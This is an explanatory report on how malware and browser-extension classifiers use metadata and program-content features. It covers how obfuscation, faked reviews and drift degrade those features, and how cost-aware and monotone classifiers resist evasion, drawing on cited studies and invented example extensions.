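# Metadata and program-content features in security classifiers: why they fail differently when attackers adapt

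## What are metadata and program-content features?

A security classifier is a program that sorts other software into malicious and benign. Developers train it on labelled examples, using a learning algorithm that searches for a rule to separate the two labels, and then apply the rule to unlabelled software. In the older method, analysts write a signature for each known piece of malware (malicious software), but this is tedious and attackers can get around the signatures. The volume of malware is also large. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites a count by the security company Kaspersky of 33 million unique malicious files in 2020.

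Most classifiers work from features, which are numbers or yes/no values computed from a program or from its listing in a store. Features fall into two families, or modalities. Metadata features describe what surrounds the code, such as the permissions a program requests, its description, its size and its publisher's history. Program-content features describe the code's strings, instructions, function calls and syntax, or its behaviour when run. The division matters for security because an attacker trying to evade a detector needs different means to alter each family. Features within a family also differ. For example, star ratings and permissions are both metadata, but strangers can inflate a rating while the browser enforces permissions, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

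### From upload to verdict

Heron Tab is an invented browser extension that replaces the blank new-tab page with a landscape photograph and secretly sends the address of every page its user visits to a remote server. Its publisher uploads a compressed archive of HTML, JavaScript, CSS and image files. The only compulsory file is the manifest, which declares the extension's components and the permissions it requests. Heron Tab's manifest requests access to the user's tabs and to all web addresses. It also names a service worker (a script that runs in the background) and a content script (a script that the browser inserts into the pages a user visits). The publisher then fills in the store listing with a description, screenshots and a statement of privacy practices.

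Li and colleagues write the next steps as two functions. A feature-extraction function φ turns the upload z, which here must include both the listing and the files, into a list of numbers, x = φ(z). A classification function g turns that list into a score between 0 and 1. The whole detector is f(z) = g(φ(z)), and it labels the upload malicious when f(z) reaches a chosen threshold τ. One can read the score as the probability that the upload is malicious, though it may need calibration first. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) adds a stage called attributes between the raw files and the features. For Heron Tab, the permission list that a parser extracts from the manifest is an attribute, and the zeros and ones that encode the list are features.

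Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues (2025), in *It's not Easy*, built detectors of this kind for browser extensions in the Chrome Web Store. They computed 2,150 metadata features and 2,457 source-code features for each extension, then trained one classifier on metadata, one on source code and one on both. Each classifier is a random forest of 300 decision trees that vote separately, and the score is the share of trees that vote "malicious". Suppose 54 of the combined classifier's 300 trees vote "malicious" for Heron Tab, giving it a score of 18%. The classifier would flag the extension at its threshold of 9.2% but pass it at 35%, a threshold the researchers also tried.

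Stores rarely decide on a submission by its classifier score alone. According to Google's *Staying Safe with Chrome Extensions* (2024), machine-learning systems examine each submission, then a staff member examines its images, description and public policies, and a deeper review of the code may follow. Google's *Chrome Web Store review process* lists new developers, new extensions, dangerous permission requests and significant code changes as signals that may prompt a closer look, and only the last of these concerns the code.

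### Metadata features

Some metadata consists of declarations that the platform enforces. An extension can use most of the browser's special functions only if its manifest declares the matching permission. Rosenzweig and colleagues encoded 70 such permissions as yes/no values, plus the 400 most common web-address patterns that extensions request. They found, counterintuitively, that benign extensions tended to request access to every address, as Heron Tab does, while malicious ones often listed many separate Google domains, such as those for Cambodia or Denmark.

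Another group, the free-text features, records whether common words occur in the description, summary or user reviews. "New", "tab" and "wallpaper" were frequent in the descriptions of malicious extensions, probably because of a large cluster of malicious new-tab wallpapers, but a benign wallpaper extension would use the same words.

File attributes, such as the size of the archive and the number of files in it, can be very informative and can be measured without reading the code. The number of files was the most important feature in the metadata classifier, with a median of 16 for benign extensions and 141 for malicious ones. Malicious extensions were also larger, averaging 11.94 MB compared with 0.85 MB for benign ones.

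The remaining metadata records history and reputation: the age of the account, the number of users, the ratings, and what else the publisher has released. In the Chrome data, publishers of malicious extensions had a median of 18 extensions in the store, compared with one for publishers with only benign extensions. Much of this metadata is missing on the day of upload. Heron Tab has no users, ratings or reviews yet, and Rosenzweig and colleagues code a missing average rating as zero. They collected their metadata from extensions that were already listed in the store, so their accuracy figures probably overstate how well the same features would work at submission.

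### Program-content features

Content features differ mainly in how much structure they recover from the code. The simplest are strings, which are pieces of readable text inside a program, such as the address of the server Heron Tab reports to. For *EMBER2024*, a public dataset of 3.2 million files for testing malware classifiers, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) searched each file for 76 strings or string patterns that may hint at its purpose. They also computed a byte histogram, which counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. Computing a histogram requires no understanding of the file format, so it works equally on a Windows program and a PDF. Other detectors count machine instructions instead of bytes.

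Function calls show more directly what a program does. Drebin, an Android detector that Li and colleagues use as an example, has yes/no features for calls that can access sensitive data, such as the call that reads a phone's device identifier. Syntax features describe the grammatical structure of a program's code. The source-code classifier for Chrome extensions uses JaSt, an earlier tool that parses JavaScript into a tree of grammatical units and measures the relative frequency of each sequence of four units. Control-flow features record which instructions or functions can follow which others.

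All of these are static features, since software can compute them without running the program. Dynamic features come from running it in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and logging what happens. *Characterizing Cryptocurrency-Themed Malicious Browser Extensions* describes interacting with each suspicious extension for about five minutes, recording processor use every ten seconds and intercepting its network traffic. This method could detect Heron Tab sending addresses. But dynamic analysis is resource-intensive, and *Light up that Droid!* (Molina-Coronado, Ruggia and colleagues, 2025) notes that it depends on the emulation method and fails when a program contains code to evade the sandbox.

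### Features on the border

Permissions have traits of both metadata and program content. They are listed outside the code, in the manifest, but they constrain what the code can do, and deleting one that an Android app needs causes an error when the app runs. Rosenzweig and colleagues count permissions as metadata, while the cryptocurrency study counts them as "programmatic features", together with syntax. Drebin includes both the permissions an app requests, from its manifest, and the permissions it actually uses, from its code. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about "metadata" simply because they classify permissions differently. This report counts permissions as metadata but takes their tie to the code into account.

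File size is hard to categorize for a different reason, because it is metadata but changes whenever the code does. Digital signatures have the reverse problem, since they are stored inside a Windows file but describe its publisher. EMBER2024 puts file size, strings, byte counts, header fields and signature details into one vector of 2,568 numbers without separating the two families. This is convenient for training but unhelpful for working out which family accounts for a classifier's performance.

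### Error rates when malware is rare

A detector's false-negative rate is the share of malicious items that it misses, and its false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags. Suppose a store receives 100 malicious and 10,000 benign extensions, and both rates are 1%. The detector flags 99 malicious extensions and 100 benign ones, so more than half of its 199 alarms are false, even though it classifies 99% of the extensions correctly. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) uses the same proportions to explain the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of interpreting error rates without considering how common the target is.

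In general, if p is the share of items that are malicious, the share of alarms that are false is

FPR × (1 − p) / [FPR × (1 − p) + (1 − FNR) × p],

where FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates. As p shrinks, the benign term takes over. In the laboratory test of the Chrome metadata classifier, about one extension in ten was malicious, and 232 of the 1,592 flagged extensions (14.6%) were benign. That is a tolerable workload for a review team, but it depends on the one in ten.

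The threshold matters as much as rarity. Rosenzweig and colleagues set their threshold by maximising Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. This is equivalent to minimising the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates, so a percentage point of either error counts equally, however many items it represents. With their combined classifier, raising the threshold from 9.2% to 35% cut the false-positive rate from 0.96% to 0.047% and raised the false-negative rate from 4.5% to 9.5%. The table applies the formula to these measured rates, assuming they stay the same as malware becomes rarer.

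| Malicious share of items | False alarms among all alarms, threshold 9.2% | False alarms among all alarms, threshold 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 34% |

It is hard to say how rare malware is in the Chrome Web Store. Google reported that less than 1% of installs in 2024 included malware, but this figure covers only the malware Google found, and it counts a popular extension millions of times because it measures installs. The cryptocurrency study identified 186 malicious extensions among 3,599 cryptocurrency-themed ones from several stores, or 5.2%. Research datasets often contain a far higher share of malware. EMBER2024's training and test sets hold equal numbers of malicious and benign files, which suits training, but the share of alarms that are false on such a test set would not carry over to a store.

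Researchers can deliberately accept many false alarms. The cryptocurrency researchers tuned their classifiers to find every malicious extension in their labelled data. Only about 35% of the alarms were correct, which they accepted because they had a second stage to check them. A store that blocked uploads automatically could not accept so many false alarms.

### Three ways a feature degrades

A feature is useful as long as its values differ between malicious and benign software. The values can change without making the feature less useful. If every publisher's files doubled in size, malicious extensions would still be larger than benign ones, and a retrained classifier would be just as accurate. A feature can also become useless while the malicious programs remain unchanged.

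The first source of degradation is obfuscation, which changes how code looks without changing what it does. Heron Tab's publisher could obfuscate its scripts so that the server address no longer appears as readable text, while the extension still sends the same data. Molina-Coronado and colleagues note that legitimate developers also use obfuscation to protect their work from copying, so it doesn't prove malice. The Chrome Web Store forbids obfuscation but permits minification, which shortens code and also makes it harder to read. Disguising code can also change metadata. Rosenzweig and colleagues found obfuscated and dead code in malicious extensions, and such padding increases file size, so hiding one feature may expose another.

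Attackers can also fake metadata without changing the code. Google does not verify the authenticity of ratings and reviews, according to its *Chrome Web Store curation and reviews*. In the cryptocurrency study, 45% of malicious extensions had a rating of four stars or more, compared with 40% of a sample of benign ones. The researchers attribute the high ratings to fake reviews. A rule that trusted well-rated extensions would have done slightly worse than chance on that data.

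The third source is ordinary change over time, which needs no deception. Concept drift is a change in the data, or in how the data relate to the labels, that makes a trained classifier less accurate. New kinds of malware cause some of it, and so do changes in benign software. If benign wallpaper extensions began to ship with 150 photographs each, the file count would stop distinguishing Heron Tab from its neighbours, even though Heron Tab had not changed. Rosenzweig and colleagues conclude that some benign extensions do come to resemble older malicious ones. The tools that extract features can also become outdated. The parser behind their syntax features failed on 3% of the extensions in their labelled data, most of which dated from before 2023, and on 15% of those published or updated in 2023, while metadata extraction failed on none.

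These sources can act together, and a fall in accuracy is not enough to identify which of them is responsible. Sometimes none is, because the feature never measured whether a program was malicious. Arp and colleagues trained Drebin on benign apps from Google's store and malicious apps from Chinese stores, and it detected 96% of the malware. When they took both kinds from Google's store, it detected 85%. One of the five strongest signs of a benign app in the first experiment was the web address of Google's store. That string is program content, but it indicated where the app came from.

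## What makes a feature hard for an attacker to change?

A detector extracts metadata features m and content features c from an upload z, written φ(z) = (m, c), and gives the upload a score f(z) = g(m, c). To disguise a malicious program, an attacker looks for a changed upload z′ that still does the harm but scores below the detection threshold, so that f(z′) < τ. The detector is robust if no such z′ exists, and fairly robust if every such z′ is hard to make.

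Li and colleagues express "still does the harm" with an oracle, a function that returns "true" when two files have the same functionality. In practice, a malware analyst or a sandbox has to serve as the oracle. It rules out many changes to a program's content but hardly any to a store listing, because Heron Tab sends the same addresses to the same server whatever its description says. When a metadata feature is hard to change, it is usually because changing it costs money or because someone else controls it.

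The size of a change matters little. Research on image classifiers usually assumes that the attacker alters a picture only slightly, because a person may look at it. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that the victim never looks at a program's bytes, so the attacker can alter as many as they like. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) note in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* that removing a single JavaScript tag may break a malicious PDF, while inserting many instructions that do nothing leaves malware working.

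This is a problem for feature-space attacks, which model an attacker as changing the numbers in φ(z) directly, usually with a penalty for large changes. Such a model might raise a PDF's object count while lowering its file size, which may be impossible with a real file. A realizable attack changes the file itself, and the feature values are then computed from the changed file.

### Control, cost, direction and dependence

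An attacker's control over a feature depends on who produces its value. Heron Tab's publisher can set the word features and the file count at will, but cannot edit the account's opening date, which the store records. Publishers can still influence some records kept by third parties, for example by inflating star ratings.

In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) studied malicious links on Twitter. They treated features of the redirect chain, the series of servers that send a visitor from the link to the final page, as largely outside a single attacker's control. Criminals buy and resell traffic along these chains, so no one of them normally decides the whole route. This argument depends on how the market works and would fail for an attacker who ran the entire chain.

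Attackers can change other features by paying. Chen and colleagues collected 6,125 posts offering Twitter accounts for sale on an underground forum. The average asking price was $1,598 for accounts with names of up to four characters and $298 for those with longer names. Prices also rose with the number of followers, so an attacker can get a higher follower count by paying more. These figures come from one forum, and a store that relied on such figures would have to keep updating them.

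Cost also depends on direction. It is easier to remove a digital signature from malware than to add one from Microsoft, an example from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*. Some features can move only one way: an account can grow older, but its owner can't backdate it. I­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­

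f a detector treats older accounts as safer, though, time works for the attacker, and the feature delays an attack without preventing it. One-way movement protects the defender only when the easy direction is the suspicious one.

Dependence is how much the harm relies on a feature. Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if changing it on its own breaks the malicious function. For example, a PDF that runs a harmful script when someone opens it needs the object that triggers the script. In three PDF detectors with yes/no features, they found 8 conserved features out of 6,087, 7 out of 961 and 4 out of 135. Most conserved features are program content, but a permission that the harmful code needs is conserved metadata. An attacker may still be able to change a conserved feature by changing something else along with it. Heron Tab has to send addresses somewhere, but it doesn't have to use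 one particular function call to do so.

### Robust extraction and robust classification

A detector can fail in feature extraction (φ) or in classification (g), and Li and colleagues define robustness separately for each. Extraction is robust if similar files get similar feature vectors. A stricter version requires similar vectors for any two files with the same functionality, however different they look. Classification is robust if similar feature vectors get the same label. When g is linear, the defender can calculate how large a change in the features g tolerates, so Li and colleagues regard extraction as the main challenge.

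How hard a metadata feature is to change depends on what the attacker edits. Rewriting the code does not change the account's age, so obfuscation does not stop a classifier from reading it correctly. A code rewrite also leaves the words in the description unchanged, but the publisher can change them by editing the listing.

A feature that is conserved in the program can still be easy to change in the vector that g receives if the feature extractor has a fault. Tong and colleagues built a detector that used only conserved features, then defeated it completely by exploiting such a fault. The malicious objects were still in the PDFs, but the extractor no longer recognised them.

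### A detector with three features

Suppose a store scores extensions on three yes/no features and flags any that reach 7 points. It gives 5 points for a description that resembles those of earlier malicious new-tab extensions, 4 for code that sends visited addresses to a server, and 2 for an account less than 30 days old. Heron Tab has all three features. Otter Log, an invented honest extension, has only the last two, because it comes from a first-time developer and backs up its users' browsing history at their request.

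| Extension | Description | Sends addresses | New account | Score | Flagged at 7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron Tab as uploaded | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 | Yes |
| Heron Tab with a new description | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | No |
| The same, 30 days later | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | No |
| Otter Log | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | No |

To test such a detector, replace every freely writable feature with its most benign value and check whether the rest still reach the threshold. If W is the set of freely writable features, H is the set of all others and wᵢ is the weight of feature i, the program stays flagged when

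Σ(i in H) wᵢxᵢ + Σ(i in W) min(wᵢv) ≥ τ,

where the minimum runs over the values v that feature i can take. The test is cautious. If a program passes, no rewriting of the features in W can hide it. If it fails, a working attack may still not exist, because the most benign values may be impossible to combine in one real program.

Heron Tab scores 6 points, too few for the store to flag it. The store could lower its threshold to 6, but it would then flag Otter Log too. After the rewrite, the two extensions have the same three feature values, so no function g of those values can separate them. The store needs another feature, such as whether the extension asks its users before sending anything.

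The description has the largest weight because it separated malicious from benign extensions best in the training data, but it is also the easiest feature to change. Real detectors can easily have the same problem. According to Tong and colleagues, features that correlate strongly with malice, such as whether a PDF names an author, often result from attackers' "laziness". When they used a standard statistical method to reduce one detector's 6,087 features to eight, only three of the eight were conserved. Ordinary training data don't show how hard each feature is to change, so a learning algorithm can't take that into account.

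### Putting a price on evasion

One response is to measure robustness as the total money and effort that the easiest successful evasion takes. For Heron Tab, that is the effort of writing a new description. Making accounts more expensive would not raise this measure, since the attacker would still rewrite the description.

In the 2019 work, Chen and colleagues used this idea to train decision trees. The defender specifies how far an attacker could afford to raise or lower each feature. When the training algorithm considers a threshold for splitting the data, it finds which examples an attacker could move across it and assumes they land on the side that is worse for the defender. In a test on malicious Twitter links, evading the best model cost 10.6 times as much as evading an ordinarily trained one. Chen and colleagues estimated the costs from their own knowledge of the field, so the ratio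 depends on the accuracy of those estimates. Allowing for larger feature changes generally reduced accuracy and increased false positives, and it didn't always make the model more robust.

This method makes evasion harder but doesn't rule it out. In 2021, Chen and colleagues aimed for guarantees that hold for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. They labelled a feature "low-cost" if an attacker could change it with trivial time, effort and money. One guarantee is that if the classifier is at least 98% confident that an account is malicious, changing any one low-cost feature can't turn the verdict to benign. Low-cost features can still decide borderline cases. A solver checks the trained classifier for counterexamples, and training continues until none remain.

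On Twitter spam accounts, this guarantee raised the false-negative rate from 13.0% to 13.9% and the false-positive rate from 2.3% to 2.6%. When five kinds of guarantee were enforced together, the false-negative rate rose to 18.4% and the false-positive rate was 2.4%. Training took a median of 29 hours, compared with about a minute for an ordinary model. The modest loss of accuracy is encouraging, but the 98% guarantee covers an attacker who changes only one easily changed feature, and a spammer can change several.

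### Monotone classifiers

A classifier is monotone if its score never falls when a feature rises. Gimenez and colleagues prove that such a classifier gives complete protection when its features are monotone too, meaning that the attacker can raise them but never lower them. If the attacker can turn a program z into z′, then φ(z) ≤ φ(z′) in every feature. The score g never falls when its inputs rise, so g(φ(z)) ≤ g(φ(z′)). A program that reached the threshold before the attack therefore still reaches it afterwards, however many changes the attacker makes.

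The argument needs both conditions. The three-feature detector is monotone because all its weights are positive, but Heron Tab escapes it by lowering the description feature. Byte histograms have the same weakness if they record proportions, because adding other bytes lowers the share of any one byte.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotone classifier on suitably processed features. The detector's own score can serve as the processed feature, so the theorem shows that such features exist but does not give a way to find them.

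To test the effect of feature choice, the researchers compared the several thousand Windows features in the EMBER set with 40 features chosen for being hard to reduce without the malware's source code. The EMBER set is an earlier version of the one in EMBER2024. The 40 features mix metadata with content, and include the number of sections in a file, the number of imported functions and signs of a removed signature. For each model, the researchers ran eight automated attacks on 200 malware samples that the model had detected. The table gives the share of samples that the model still detected under every attack. It also gives the model's accuracy as AUC, the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one.

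| Classifier | AUC, EMBER | Withstood attack, EMBER | AUC, 40 features | Withstood attack, 40 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotone gradient-boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% | 76.2% | 100% |

With the EMBER features, the monotone restriction reduced accuracy and gave no protection. With the 40 chosen features, it removed the last percentage point of vulnerability, but AUC fell from 92.3% to 76.2%. Most of the practical gain came from choosing the features, and Gimenez and colleagues prefer the ordinary random forest. However, each attack had only 60 seconds per sample, so an attacker with more time might do better against the models that have no guarantee.

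Monotone classifiers are most useful against attackers who add harmless material. If the store also subtracted 5 points for a detailed privacy policy, the publisher could lower Heron Tab's score just by adding one. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) shows that linear models and common neural networks have the same weakness, because they begin by summing the contributions of all features, so benign contributions can cancel malicious ones.

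One study tested detectors on 224,965 Android apps from Google Play, using Drebin's mixture of manifest and code features. The strongest attack used knowledge of the model and added code from benign apps. It evaded one of the earlier non-monotone detectors 64.4% of the time and each of the others at least 95.7% of the time, but it never evaded a monotone detector.

Making the models monotone lowered their F1 scores, which combine the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are correct. A linear model fell from 30.5% to 23.6%, and a neural network fell from 37.5% to 13.1%. Herzog and colleagues designed a detector, MalSets, that keeps the strongest signals among an app's features instead of summing them all. It reached 38.4% with the monotone restriction and 48.1% without it.

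Part of this loss is unavoidable. If a benign app has every feature of a malicious app plus others, a monotone detector must score the benign app at least as high. Herzog and colleagues found that this problem affected 32% of malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when it used every feature. The guarantee also covers only the addition of features, not the removal or obfuscation of malicious ones.

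### Hard to change does not mean useful

Being hard to change helps a feature keep distinguishing malicious uploads from benign ones under attack, but only if the feature distinguishes them in the first place. For example, if the store gives every upload a random serial number, no publisher can alter it, but it carries no information about whether the upload is malicious.

Conserved features, which an attack needs in order to work, may not distinguish malicious files from benign ones. A malicious script in a PDF may need the objects that organise the document's pages, but benign PDFs have those objects too. The detector that Tong and colleagues built from eight conserved features withstood their main attack every time, but on ordinary files it missed 11% of malicious PDFs when they set its false-positive rate at 4%. If 1% of files were malicious, about 82% of its alarms would be false. Gimenez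 and colleagues report that a detector trained to select robust features dropped some that describe a program's exports (the functions it offers to other programs), probably because they did not help to identify malware.

Some features that are easy to change are still worth keeping, since many attackers never bother to change them. If a description feature catches 60% of malicious uploads and half of the publishers learn to avoid it, it still catches 30%. The store can still use it as a reason for suspicion, provided that a harmless-looking description never cancels evidence from the code.

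## What does obfuscation do to each kind of feature?

Obfuscating a program changes some of its feature values but not others, so how much it hurts a detector depends on which values the detector relied on. Molina-Coronado and colleagues measured both the feature changes and the effect on detectors for Android apps, using seven families of static features, five obfuscation strategies and three open-source tools.

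### What each strategy hides

Renaming gives classes, methods and fields meaningless names, which hides the hints in the original names. Junk code adds useless instructions and reorders the useful ones, which hides the original instruction sequences. Call indirection routes a call through extra methods, which hides the direct link between the calling code and the code it reaches. Reflection, a Java feature for looking up a method by name while the program runs, hides which method the code will call. Encryption keeps text and other resources unreadable until the app needs them, which hides strings such as web addresses.

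Even renaming has limits. Android finds certain methods by name, and an app that renamed those would stop working.

### How the researchers measured the damage

Molina-Coronado and colleagues drew their apps from AndroZoo, a research archive of more than 20 million Android packages. They labelled an app malicious if at least seven antivirus engines on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged it, and benign if none did. They discarded apps that already showed signs of obfuscation and ran the obfuscation tools on the rest, both benign and malicious. For each feature family, they trained a random forest on 2,556 unobfuscated apps and compared its decisions on 6,260 other apps before and after obfuscation.

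Three of the families are metadata: permissions; components (the screens, background services and other parts that an app declares in its manifest); and file-related features, such as package size and the number of files of each type. Three are program content: strings, API functions (which ready-made library functions the code calls) and opcodes (counts of pairs of consecutive instructions). The last family, "ad hoc", contains features used in earlier detectors because they were considered resistant to obfuscation. It includes both certificate details and traces of how data moves through the code.

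Persistence is the share of feature values that stay the same. For yes/no features, the researchers computed it as

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

where A is the set of features present in the original app and B is the set present in the obfuscated one. Features that both versions lack do not count. If an app has ten features and obfuscation adds ten more without removing any, persistence is 10/20, or 0.5, although the app has lost nothing. For features that are counts, any change at all makes the value a mismatch, so going from 10 to 11 weighs as much as going from 10 to 1,000.

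Insensitivity is the same overlap formula applied to a classifier's decisions. If it is computed over the apps that the classifier flags, a value near 0 means that the classifier flagged almost entirely different apps before and after obfuscation, not that every verdict flipped. Accuracy here is the average of the share of malware detected and the share of benign apps passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

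| Feature family | Average persistence | Average insensitivity | Accuracy on clean apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 0.977 | 0.968 | 0.855 |
| Components | 0.939 | 0.961 | 0.825 |
| API functions | 0.751 | 0.939 | 0.923 |
| Opcodes | 0.751 | 0.827 | 0.816 |
| Strings | 0.833 | 0.874 | 0.912 |
| File-related | 0.907 | 0.197 | 0.534 |
| Ad hoc | 0.722 | 0.540 | 0.812 |

The published average of 0.827 for opcodes looks like a mistake, because the 13 individual results average 0.775. The ranking is the same with either average.

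### Unchanged values, changed decisions

More than 90% of file-related values survived obfuscation, yet the decisions based on them collapsed, while decisions based on API values mostly held even though about a quarter of those values changed. Molina-Coronado and colleagues conclude that persistence is a poor guide to robustness, although researchers often use it as one.

Call indirection lowered the persistence of API features to 0.49 with two of the tools and 0.72 with the third, but insensitivity stayed at 1.0 with all three. The strategy adds new methods and leaves the original calls in place. With two of the tools, the feature extractor wrongly recorded many of the added methods as new API features. These features were not in the training data, so no decision tree had a rule about them. The trees kept using the original calls, and their decisions did not change.

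The collapse of the file-related model doesn't show what obfuscation would do to file attributes that work well, such as the file count that was the strongest metadata feature for Chrome extensions. Even on unobfuscated apps, the model was little better than guessing, flagging 26.5% of the malware and 19.7% of the benign apps. It probably relies on accidental patterns in its training data, so any disturbance can change its decisions unpredictably. Junk code, for instance, changes the package size a great deal.

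The ad hoc features are stronger evidence for the same point, because their model was 81% accurate to begin with. Under reflection, 85% to 89% of their values stayed the same, but insensitivity fell to between 0.24 and 0.62, depending on the tool. The model evidently relied most on the few values that changed.

A model with high insensitivity can still raise too many false alarms. The permissions model was the steadiest of the seven, but it flagged 15.6% of benign apps while detecting 86.7% of malware. If 1% of apps were malicious, about 95% of its alarms would be false. The API model would do only slightly better, with about 90% false alarms.

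### Damage depends on the strategy

The damage depends on the obfuscation strategy, so an average over all five hides differences between them. The next table gives insensitivity for each strategy, averaged over the tools that could apply it. The last column gives the lowest result for any one combination of tool and strategy.

| Feature family | Renaming | Junk code | Call indirection | Reflection | Encryption | Lowest single result |
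|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Components | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| API functions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Opcodes | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Strings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| File-related | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Ad hoc | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.01 |

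Encryption left at most 3% of string values intact, while the other four obfuscation strategies changed none of the string model's decisions. Junk code did similar damage to opcodes, leaving between 11% and 27% of their values unchanged, because it adds instructions to the sequences that the classifier counts.

The last column matters more than the average when the attacker chooses the strategy, because someone who wants to evade a string-based detector will not pick renaming. API functions look much weaker by this measure than by their average of 0.939, but permissions and components still score higher than all the program-content families.

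The low API figure comes from one tool's version of reflection, which hid many more calls than the other two tools' versions. Insensitivity with those two was at least 0.946. The effect of renaming also varied by tool. One tool renamed nearly everything, including parts of the Android framework, and left 22% of component values intact, while a more selective tool left 99.9% intact. A study that used only one of these tools could have reported either that renaming changes most component features or that it changes almost none.

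### Why permissions looked so stable

These tools edit code and have little reason to touch the list of requested permissions, so a persistence of 1.0 under junk code is almost guaranteed. An attacker with the source code could request permissions that the app doesn't need, or redesign the app to need fewer. Molina-Coronado and colleagues tested neither, so their experiment is not evidence that permissions are conserved features.

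Even so, permission values did change when two of the tools applied reflection. The researchers explain that reflection can hide calls to functions that require a permission. This suggests that their permission features, like Drebin's, depended on the code as well as the manifest.

The researchers tested each strategy only on its own, because there were too many possible combinations and orderings to test, and they left packing for future work. They also warn that the tools sometimes altered library code in ways that may break an app when it runs, so some of the obfuscated apps may not strictly be realizable attacks. The tools often failed, and one succeeded on only 28% of apps on average, so the results cover only the apps that the tools could obfuscate.

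### Packed Windows programs

Packing goes further than any of the five strategies. A packer compresses or encrypts a whole program and attaches a routine that restores it in memory when it runs, so a static analyser mostly reads the packer's output rather than the original code. Many researchers assumed this would make static features useless. Others had published classifiers that seemed to work well on packed malware, but sceptics suspected these had only learned to recognise packing.

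In *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) tested these views on 50,724 Windows programs: 4,396 unpacked benign ones, 12,647 packed benign ones and 33,681 packed malicious ones. They also ran the whole collection through nine widely used packers, producing about 290,000 more files whose packer they knew. They extracted up to 56,543 static features from each file.

In one experiment, researchers trained and tested a random forest on benign and malicious programs that had all gone through the same packer, so the classifier could not use the presence of packing to tell them apart. It still worked, with false-positive rates between 3.5% and 9.9% and false-negative rates between 2.7% and 8.9%, depending on the packer. Packers evidently leave some useful traces of the original program.

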